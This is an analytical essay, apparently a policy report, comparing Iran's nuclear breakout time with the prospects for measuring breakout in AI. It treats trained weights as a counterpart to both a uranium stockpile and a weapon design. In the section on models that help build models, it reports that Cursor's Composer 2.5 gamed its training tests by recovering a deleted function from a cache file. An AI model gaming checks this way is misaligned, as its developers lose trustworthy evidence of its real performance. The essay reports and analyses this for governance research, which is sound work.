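In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former official of the US nuclear weapons agency called making the material the "long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest step. The history of the Hiroshima bomb supports this. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, reconstructed its timetable in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran (2005)). The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge sent uranium to Los Alamos in batches over about a year. Los Alamos had assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts before the last of it arrived, and then finished the final uranium components in nine days or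 less. The bomb was a gun-type design, which is simpler than the implosion type Iran worked on, so the example understates the weaponization work Iran would face. But it shows that a state with everything else ready may need only days once it has the uranium.

But enrichment is slow only for a state that starts from little or nothing, and Iran was no longer in that position after it abandoned the JCPOA's caps.

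### Secret enrichment

The weakest part of the argument, even in 2015, was the claim that other governments would see Iran making the material. At declared plants they very probably would have. Centrifuge plants release tiny particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces and analyse precisely, and the Crisis Group expected any trace of uranium enriched above civilian levels to set off an alarm. But US intelligence judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely make the material at secret sites than race to make it at declared ones, so the one-year figure applied to the less likely route.

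Past cases supported that judgement. The Crisis Group noted that North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania had all tried the secret route, with varying success. Iran had built both its enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret and declared them only after others exposed them.

Centrifuges make a hidden plant more practical than older enrichment methods did. According to an analysis that Cochran quotes, a plant doing 5,000 SWU a year, roughly enough to make one bomb a year from natural uranium, would cover about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court. It would draw less than 100 kilowatts. The machines run under vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in, and very little uranium escapes for inspectors to detect. Such a building is not much easier to spot than a weapons workshop.

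Supporters of the deal could answer that its supply-chain monitoring made a hidden plant hard to equip. Defense One added that making a bomb only at secret sites would take much longer than a dash. The Washington Institute described a quicker variant, in which Iran enriches to reactor grade at a declared plant and moves that gas to a small undeclared one, leaving the hidden plant only about a third of the total enrichment work. The permitted stock was well short of one bomb's worth, though, so Iran would have had to divert several batches of gas that inspectors were measuring.

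The numerical limits made a dash slow, and the supply-chain monitoring made a sneak-out risky, but no one could express the second effect in months. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment in Iran since the deal. This lack of evidence was more reassuring before February 2021, while inspectors could still watch the workshops.

### Whether anyone would see the weapons work

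In August 2024 a spokesperson for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said those agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. If that is right, weaponization would also give some warning, and the argument for leaving it out of the clock is much weaker.

The evidence is mixed on whether foreign governments can detect weaponization work. US agencies knew enough about Iran's old programme to conclude in 2007 that Iran had halted it in 2003, and a 2011 IAEA report described Iranian work on detonators and on shaping uranium metal. In June 2025 Israel knew of enough weaponization sites to target them in its bombing. But foreign governments did not have the programme's archive, which included a weapon design, until Israeli agents seized it in 2018, some fifteen years after the work officially stopped. FDD reports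 that Iran had by then scattered the remaining activities among military and civilian sites. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control points out that turning uranium gas into metal parts takes only dual-use industrial equipment, and that Iran could do it on a laboratory scale that would be hard to detect.

The ODNI claim is also hard to test, because an agency does not know about the projects it has missed. Noticing a project is easier than estimating when it will finish, and a clock requires that estimate. Intelligence officers might learn that a group of physicists has gone back to work on explosives without learning whether the group is two months or two years from finishing.

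The Arms Control Association accepted that these steps are easier to hide and harder to quantify, but objected to leaving them out. It argued that they would take some time, during which other governments could act, and that people who hear "one week to breakout" often think it means one week to a bomb. This is a fair complaint about how politicians used the number, but a less persuasive reason to relax the limits, because governments can do much less once Iran has the material. A bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium metal occupies about a litre and a half. FDD warned that if Iran got its uranium into deeply buried sites, it might be able to complete a weapon unimpeded unless the United States and its allies had precise intelligence. It also warned that Iran might move the material only two months before finishing. Sanctions and air strikes on enrichment plants would come too late to matter.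 It made sense for negotiators setting limits to treat weaponization time as a possible bonus, but a president deciding whether Iran is about to have a bomb would be mistaken to ignore it.

### The ban in Section T

The JCPOA restricts weaponization even though negotiators left it out of the clock. Section T of the deal's first annex bars Iran from four activities that could help it develop a bomb. Iran may not use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices or work on explosively driven neutron sources. It also may not develop or use explosive systems that fire at many points at once, or the special cameras and X-ray equipment that record such explosions, if they are suitable for a nuclear device. The joint commission can approve monitored non-nuclear uses of these explosive systems and recording equipment.

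The ban has no end date, whereas the main limit on centrifuges was to last ten years. It also sets no quantities, so negotiators could not trade a prohibition on computer modelling the way they could trade centrifuges against gas.

Verification became a public dispute in 2017. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification from the deal's parties would help. Opponents of the deal said the agency could not check Section T. Jarrett Blanc of the Carnegie Endowment disagreed in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017). The agency had reported in August that it was verifying Section T, and it reportedly thought it could do 90 to 95 percent of the job under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than the basic safeguards do. For the rest, it could use the JCPOA's procedure for demanding access to suspicious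 sites, including military ones. Blanc also argued that if US intelligence had seen any banned work, opponents of the deal inside the Trump administration would have publicized it.

IAEA technical staff reportedly also wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment as a baseline, and wanted an agreed list of technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc thought that Iran would fill the declaration with omissions and falsehoods, and that a list might in effect permit anything just below its thresholds. Russia was reluctant to give the agency new tools for Section T because it did not want the IAEA to expand into disarmament.

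Albright had raised the problem of a baseline two years earlier. The Obama administration told Congress that Iran was unlikely to admit its past weapons programme and that inspectors did not need an admission. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, objected that the United States might not know what weapons work had continued after 2003, how far it had gone, where it took place or who did it. Albright thought that unless Iran cooperated on those questions, the IAEA would find it almost impossible to confirm that no such work was going on.

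Blanc is probably right that a false declaration would have told inspectors little. If a state declares a false amount of uranium, inspectors can weigh what is there and find the discrepancy, but they have no equivalent way to check its account of what its physicists have learned.

The institute later looked for violations in the open literature. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) surveys several hundred recent Iranian academic papers, examines 157 of them closely, and concludes that Iran was likely breaking the modelling ban by spreading the work among universities and presenting it as civilian or conventional military research. The papers show that many Iranian researchers can run and modify the relevant kinds of code. They are weaker evidence of a weapons project, because the 157 were chosen for their relevance and similar codes have other uses.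 If 157 published papers are not enough to establish whether a state is breaking the ban, inspectors would have had little chance of estimating from unpublished work how many months weaponization would take.

### The IAEA's conversion time

The IAEA faced a similar choice decades before the Iran talks. Its inspectors are supposed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in time for other governments to react, so the agency had to estimate how fast a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. In 1977 an advisory group provided provisional figures, which the agency adopted as guidelines for planning inspections.

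The basic measure is conversion time, which the IAEA defines in its Safeguards Glossary as the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The agency cautiously assumes that the state already has all the facilities it needs, has tested its processes, for instance on dummy parts, and has made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear components. It leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the final device. In effect, it assumes the state has already finished nearly all of weaponization in secret.

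The IAEA then set timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion. The table combines the conversion times from the agency's 2022 glossary with the goals from the 2001 edition.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
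| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit, and the IAEA can relax them for states where it is satisfied there is no undeclared material. Cochran found the first row puzzling because, on the agency's own assumptions, a state could divert metal just after an inspection and finish making components about three weeks before the next one. He also thought that even a month was far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would barely have time to write their report to the board. He said that limited money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals called for.

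Conversion time begins about where breakout time ends. In 2015, adding one to three weeks of conversion to a one-year breakout hardly mattered, because the total was still about a year. Breakout time treats uranium at 60 percent as still needing enrichment, but the IAEA classes anything at 20 percent or above as direct-use material, which a state can make into bomb components without enriching it further. By the agency's standard, Iran's later stock of 60 percent gas was only weeks from finished metal parts if everything else was ready, and the clock did not measure that readiness.

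### When enrichment took only a week

By 2022 Iran needed about a week to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Conversion would add a few weeks, so a state that had already done the rest of the weapons work could have a device in about a month, while a state that had done none of it would need perhaps a year. The difference now depended almost entirely on work that negotiators had left out of the clock because outsiders could not measure it, so knowing whether breakout would take seven days or twelve no longer helped much.

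The Institute for Science and International Security's *We need a new discussion about Iran's nuclear weapons work* (2024) argued that US intelligence could avoid the subject of weaponization for years because Iran was many months away from having enough weapons-grade uranium. Iranian officials were meanwhile dropping hints. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* recounts that in February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared a bomb to a car and said on television that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine. It also quotes Moniz, who by then was calling Iran a "threshold state".

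The US government changed its public wording in the same year. The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment still stated that Iran was not "undertaking the key nuclear weapons-development activities" it would need for a testable device. ODNI's assessment that July omitted the sentence. FDD connects the omission with reports that US and Israeli agencies had seen possible weaponization work. In 2025 the intelligence agencies did not restore the sentence, writing instead that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that the supreme leader had not reauthorized the programme suspended in 2003. Dropping the sentence did not amount to asserting the opposite, but the newer wording rules out less, because a government can complete a good deal of preparatory research without building a weapon or formally restarting a programme.

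The IAEA's public position was even narrower. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that in June 2025 the agency had no information indicating a "structured systematic" programme to build a weapon, which does not rule out scattered research.

When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, it struck weaponization facilities as well as enrichment plants. FDD's *Location of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Uncertain* (2025) argued that Iran might have moved its highly enriched uranium to secret sites, but probably could not build a weapon soon because Israel had destroyed the means of making one. This treats weaponization as a dependable delay, which the original clock was designed not to do. The Wisconsin Project was more cautious. Israel had damaged the plant at Esfahan that converts enriched gas to metal, and Iran could not make weapon components without such a plant, but it could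 already have another one or build one.

Estimates since then have again depended on the uranium. Iran Watch calculated that Iran could, in theory, make the fuel for a small arsenal less than a month after setting up secret sites if it could recover most of its material and some centrifuges, but might need several years if it could recover little. Iran would also have to do some weaponization work. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* cites a March 2026 New York Times report that US and Israeli intelligence were watching the Esfahan site, where Iran had stored some of its 60 percent uranium, and were highly confident they would see any attempt to move it.

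The political part of the 2025 assessment is also out of date. It rested on a decision by Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the February 2026 strikes. Zimmt (2026) writes in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* that Iran spent decades aiming for the ability to build a bomb without building one, believing this would deter attack with fewer drawbacks than having one. Two rounds of strikes have strengthened the position of Iranians who want to reconsider that policy. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment does not address Iran's weaponization work, and the Congressional Research Service says the current estimate of how long that work would take is unclear.

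## Trained weights compared with a stockpile of enriched uranium

Iran's breakout time depended on how fast its centrifuges could enrich uranium and how much enrichment it had already done on its stockpile of uranium gas. An estimate of breakout time for AI would need a counterpart for each. People who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly talk about chips, which are more like the centrifuges than the stockpile.

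### Chips or weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the production of enriched uranium with the production of trained AI models. Uranium ore is made into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, which is then enriched to produce low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, raw materials are made into chips, which are then used to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them.

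Taken literally, the analogy puts chips in the place of yellowcake. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is inexact, because training doesn't turn chips into anything. A chip processes data much as a centrifuge processes gas, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant.

The footnote is a better guide for estimating breakout time. Building a bomb would have used up Iran's enriched uranium, but the centrifuges would still have been there to enrich the next batch. Chips also remain after a training run. They determine how fast a developer can work, so the weights are more likely to represent work already done.

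Most of what Sastry and colleagues find encouraging concerns chips, while their points about weights are mostly warnings. Governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre with serial numbers, tamper-proofing and inspections, as they do with nuclear material, although chips are harder to catch at a port because they are not radioactive. An inspector can infer a fairly narrow set of uses from a batch of enriched uranium, but a capable model has many uses. Sastry and colleagues also find no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing a model's weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise skip the compute needed for training.

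The same paper rates the inputs and output of AI training on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect them, restrict access to them and measure them, and how concentrated their supply is. Compute scores high on all four, while a trained model scores high on concentration, medium on restricting access, and low on detection and measurement.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also chose chips as the counterpart to the uranium that the IAEA accounts for. He saw no obvious equivalent in AI to the particles that centrifuges scatter, and noted that AI inspectors would therefore lack one of the agency's best tools.

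An agreement could adapt material accountancy to chips. Whether it should also treat weights as a stockpile depends on how much work they store.

### How much work the weights store

Enriched uranium and trained weights both come from large, fairly conspicuous processes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, the first training run, as highly data- and compute-intensive. The data centres can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

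Whoever holds a model's trained weights can train it further without first having to train a base model. Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, did this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the resulting model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two programming benchmarks, one of them Cursor's own. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI likewise reused the base model of GPT-4o for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains came from later training.

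The strongest reason to think of weights as a stockpile is that both hold the results of work already done. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The comparable figure for a model is the share of its total training compute used by the end of pretraining, the first training run. The rest goes into post-training, much of it into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well.

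The base model accounts for a small share of the compute used to train Composer 2.5. Cursor said that 85 percent of the compute budget went into additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Moonshot trained the base model, so the other 15 percent is presumably the compute it used.

Controlled experiments give higher shares. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looks for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between the first run and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, tiny by current standards, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew, leaving 95 to 68 percent for the first run.

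The right-hand column of the table gives the enrichment level at which the same share of the work for one bomb has been done, calculated from the separative work formula with the same 0.3 percent tails as before.

| Starting point | Share of the work already done | Equivalent enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor fuel | 64% | 3.67% |
| Lowest level of highly enriched uranium | 90% | 20% |
| Base of the small test model, low budget | 95% | about 37% |
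| Base of the small test model, high budget | 68% | about 4.3% |
| Base of Composer 2.5 | about 15% | just under 1% |

In terms of the ratio of work done to work remaining, Cursor started with the equivalent of material barely richer than natural uranium. That ratio is about 9.5 for a state holding uranium enriched to 20 percent, compared with less than 0.2 for Cursor's starting point.

Composer 2.5 is probably near one end of the range. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025), Patel and Kourabi wrote that labs were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, which would have put most models of that time closer to the 20 percent row. By January 2026 they reported that labs had made scaling it their priority. This trend may not continue. In the larger models that *Understanding Reasoning* covers, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the share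 of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining could work better.

The compute share also understates the value of a good base model. In the same experiments, at small budgets, extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weaker starting model. With a worse base, Cursor might have needed far more than 15 percent extra compute to get the same result, or might not have been able to get it at all.

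The totals above leave out the research that comes before a final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 percent at another, Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. Much of what the companies learned is in their code and their engineers' heads. Similarly, Iran's enriched gas did not contain what its engineers had learned over years of getting centrifuges to work.

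Trained weights store work, as enriched uranium does, but the share they store varies. Every state that enriches uranium to 20 percent with the same tails assay has done the same 90 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The share of total training compute stored in a base model depends on how its developer divided compute between pretraining and later training, so it can change with the next model.

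### What taking the weights away would do

The nuclear deal with Iran cut the country's stockpile of enriched uranium gas to 300 kg, which by the earlier calculation lengthened breakout time from about five months to nearly twelve. Some proposals for AI agreements would have developers destroy trained weights for the same reason, to lengthen breakout time.

The effect of losing trained weights depends on how quickly a developer could replace them. The developer would still have its data, code and experimental results, so it would have to repeat only the final training run. For OpenAI in 2024, that run took about a tenth of a year's research compute.

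The time this takes depends on the chips. Cursor is training its next model with SpaceXAI, whose Colossus 2 data centre has the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Denain and Wu assume that a chip of that class peaks at just under 10^15 operations a second and that a developer gets 15 to 35 percent of that peak during pretraining. If the whole site worked on one run, it would perform 10^26 operations, a threshold regulators have used, in about three to eight days. A run ten times as large would take five to eleven weeks.

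Destroying weights while such a site kept running would therefore cause a delay of only weeks. Similarly, neither of the JCPOA's main limits would have been enough without the other.

Published models also limit how far removing a developer's weights can set it back. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A developer that lost its own weights could start from a model like that. Iran had no comparable public supply of enriched uranium.

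### No counterpart to 25 kg

Critics of the one-year estimate disputed whether a bomb needs the full 25 kg of uranium-235, but both sides agreed that uranium-235 was the material to measure. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to decide what to measure.

Training compute is the easiest thing to count, but it's an unreliable guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor and still got better results on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. By contrast, enriching one bomb's worth of uranium takes the same amount of separative work, for the same feed and tails, whether the centrifuges are old or new.

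In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. His figures show loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, asked labs to agree on limits to how capable AI gets, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

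According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and the models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76. A limit on how low loss may go could in principle work like the 3.67 percent ceiling on Iran's enrichment.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two objections. The first is that each lab measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company isn't comparable to 0.76 at another. Labs could probably fix this by agreeing on a common test set, though they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data. The second objection is harder to answer. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, because OpenAI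 trained o1 further after the first run. It is as if two cylinders of uranium gas had the same enrichment but one was much closer to a bomb.

Even a finished file of weights has no single level of capability. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that giving AI agents larger compute allowances while they worked changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A model could therefore stay within an inspector's capability limit under a small allowance and exceed it under a large one. An inspector's measurement of a uranium sample's enrichment doesn't depend on the resources its owner later uses.

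The other difficulty is choosing the end point. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even the crudest weapon changes how other states treat it. AI's value, they argue, rises with performance, with no comparable moment of acquisition. The trend in test scores fits this argument. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index was already rising when it began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024.

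The contrast between a binary nuclear threshold and gradual gains in AI is slightly overstated. Critics of the one-bomb standard thought a single untested device would be worth little to Iran, so a nuclear programme also gains value by degrees after the first weapon. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting, binary advantage. OpenAI's account of mathematics suggests that particular abilities can also appear within a fairly narrow band, even while the general measure improves smoothly.

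Breakout time can be measured from a starting point that negotiators simply choose, such as the limits of 3.67 percent enrichment and 300 kg of uranium, which physics did not require. But the endpoint of 25 kg came from an estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs, and states that distrusted each other could still accept it. In an AI agreement, negotiators would have to choose both the starting point and the endpoint, and a government that wanted a longer or shorter breakout time could argue for moving either one.

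### Models that help to build models

A stockpile of uranium enriched to 20 percent leaves a state with less work to do to reach weapons grade, but it doesn't make the centrifuges spin any faster. A trained model can speed up the work of developing the next model.

Composer 2.5 is one example of this. To create training tasks, Cursor gave an AI agent a working codebase with a large set of tests and had it delete particular features. The model in training then had to rebuild them, and the tests scored its work. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. The new model also found ways to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file. Cursor diagnosed the problem using AI monitoring agents.

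A model can also help developers who don't own it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. MiniMax could do this with access to Claude's answers and without its weights.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a developer has to cover some distance between a permitted model and a prohibited one, and completes each quarter of it one and a half times as fast as the quarter before. If the first quarter takes 12 months, the others take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, about 29 in total. At the halfway point just under nine months remain, whereas a constant pace over the same 29 months would leave more than 14. Setting the permitted level at the halfway point would therefore give a much shorter breakout time than a uranium-style calculation suggests.

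The last quarters might also be harder than the first, which would have the opposite effect. There is no agreed figure for the size of either. The Iran calculation was reliable because the remaining work was known and each centrifuge ran at a roughly constant speed. A similar estimate for AI would have neither advantage.

### Civilian and dangerous uses in one file

The JCPOA's enrichment cap did little to limit Iran's legitimate nuclear power, because most power reactors don't need uranium enriched above a few percent. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that this separation between civilian and weapons uses made non-proliferation much easier, and that AI has nothing like it. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero point out that fine-tuning, a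 short round of extra training, can remove those guardrails cheaply.

The line between civilian and military uranium is less sharp than it is made to sound, since some research reactors run on 20 percent enriched uranium and some naval reactors on weapons-grade fuel. The nuclear deal was workable because the dual-use items were mostly the enrichment machines, while inspectors could measure the gas's enrichment level and compare it with what a reactor needed.

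Trained weights are themselves dual-use. A limit low enough to rule out dangerous uses would also rule out many that companies and governments want, so the parties would have more reason to raise the limit, and to cheat on it, than they had with reactor fuel.

### Whether AI has an input that outsiders can withhold

Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI has no input scarce enough to control. They describe the non-proliferation regime as in essence an export cartel for nuclear materials, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce enough for that, they argue. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the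 need for chips. And if freely available models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business and military purposes, withholding the newest chips won't achieve much.

The argument for treating chips as such an input is that very few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Baker also found that the supply of high-end chips is highly concentrated, while the uranium industry is relatively decentralized.

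Recent figures suggest that the concentration still matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries and does not account for smuggled chips. But it is what one would expect if Chinese manufacturers still lagged more than a year after Horowitz and Kahn called the lead temporary.

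They also make uranium look easier to withhold than it was. Iran had its own uranium mines but at first lacked enrichment plants, which it built despite export controls. In both cases the barrier is equipment that is hard to make, and by Sastry and colleagues' figures the barrier is higher for chips.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up. A breakout clock only measures a delay, so their argument is stronger against a plan to stop AI from spreading permanently than against a plan to keep a rival a certain number of months from a particular capability.

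Improving algorithms make breakout time a less reliable measure for AI than for uranium. The separative work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium stays the same however skilled the engineers are, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. Sastry and colleagues expect this, and suggest that limits on compute may do more to delay a capability's spread than to prevent it. An agreement that capped chips would have to lower the cap regularly to keep breakout time constant.

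## Trained weights compared with a weapon design

Trained weights are like a stockpile of enriched uranium in that both store work already done. But weights are also information, and in that respect they are more like a weapon design. A thief can copy weights or bomb drawings while the owner keeps the original, whereas stealing uranium reduces the owner's stockpile.

Trained weights and weapon designs both take up little storage space. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized a little over 1,000 megabytes of computer files, including warhead designs, from a family of nuclear smugglers. A large model's weights are hundreds of times bigger but just as portable. An air strike on the data centre that trained the model would destroy chips and buildings, but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

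Copies are also hard to get back. Klyman and Piliero point out that other governments can fairly easily notice a state shipping reactors, centrifuges or scientists across a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

Governments have been trying to keep bomb designs secret for eighty years, and their record gives some evidence of how well secrecy can limit the spread of such information.

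### What three physicists could work out

In the early 1960s US officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to get the bomb. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California assigned two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, the physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that a raised eyebrow couldn't give them a hint.

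Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen an implosion weapon over a simpler type they could have completed much sooner, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They believed the design was credible without a test. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

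The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment proves as much as people claim. Censors removed the parts of the report that would settle whether the design worked. In the uncensored passages, Livermore's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with two figures from the physicists and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. He argues that the hardest part of designing a weapon is knowing that it will work, and that the United States and the Soviet Union gained that confidence from thousands of tests.

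A document declassified since then weakens his case a little. In it, Frank introduces the official briefings on the experiment and calls it a success. That is better evidence than a remark recalled decades later, although Frank could have called the design a success even if its yield had fallen well short of the prediction. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore's recruits ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

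The costs are easier to establish than the yield. The experiment's planners assumed that the imaginary country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million to make its plutonium. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Even if making the design reliable had taken ten times the work, the design work would have been a small part of the programme.

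### Designs in Libya and Iran

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who ran a black market in nuclear technology, charged more for centrifuges than for a warhead design. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) traces one such design from China, which tested the weapon in 1966, to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and then through Khan to Libya. Albright thought the design was an ideal incentive for customers to buy Khan's centrifuges.

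Libya received the documents in late 2001 or early 2002. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), inspectors found no sign that Libya had done any work with them, and judged that it could not have made weapon components. By then Libya had been trying to enrich uranium for about twenty years. A foreign expert had worked there until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Libya obtained some of Khan's centrifuge drawings in 1991, but did not successfully test a single machine until 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a better model, but the components that arrived included no rotating parts. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had produced no enriched uranium.

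Libya is a weak test because it had too little industry to use the design even if it had bought enriched uranium. Iran was far more capable. *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, by Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), is based on a briefing by Israeli officials about the weapons archive their agents had taken from Tehran. According to the Israeli assessment, by 2003 Iran had obtained several foreign designs, refined them and settled on one of its own. It planned to make five bombs and carry out an underground test, but it had hardly any centrifuges running. One document included a budget for buying highly enriched uranium abroad.

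The visiting researchers saw only selected documents and could not authenticate them, and Iran says the archive is a fabrication. The researchers found it convincing because it fitted what was already public. They noted that foreign intelligence agencies and the IAEA had uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce nuclear material. However, Israel and the United States knew about a tunnel Iran had dug for making bomb components but had not realised it was nuclear-related.

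Iran kept its knowledge after Israel took part of its archive. Israeli officials estimated that they had removed about a fifth of the archive and that some 70 percent of the programme's staff had moved to a successor organisation. Arnold and colleagues concluded that if Iran was closer to being able to build a weapon than people had thought, limits on its production of material mattered even more. A panel convened for the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* also stressed limits on material.

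### How much time secrecy bought

The files that the Swiss seized from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, smugglers who had worked with Khan, contained designs for smaller and more advanced warheads than the one in Libya. In November 2007 the Swiss cabinet decided to destroy the files, under IAEA supervision, to keep them from terrorists. But according to Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, investigators had reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. An IAEA official asked Albright how the authorities could recover the designs when they were not sure who had them. Nobody has publicly established whether Iran or North Korea received a copy.

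American law tries to prevent such leaks by protecting bomb designs more strictly than other secrets. Most information becomes classified only when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "restricted data" unless the government releases it. The restriction applies from the moment anyone works the information out, so lawyers call it "born secret". That is why Livermore's physicists needed security clearances to work from library books. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

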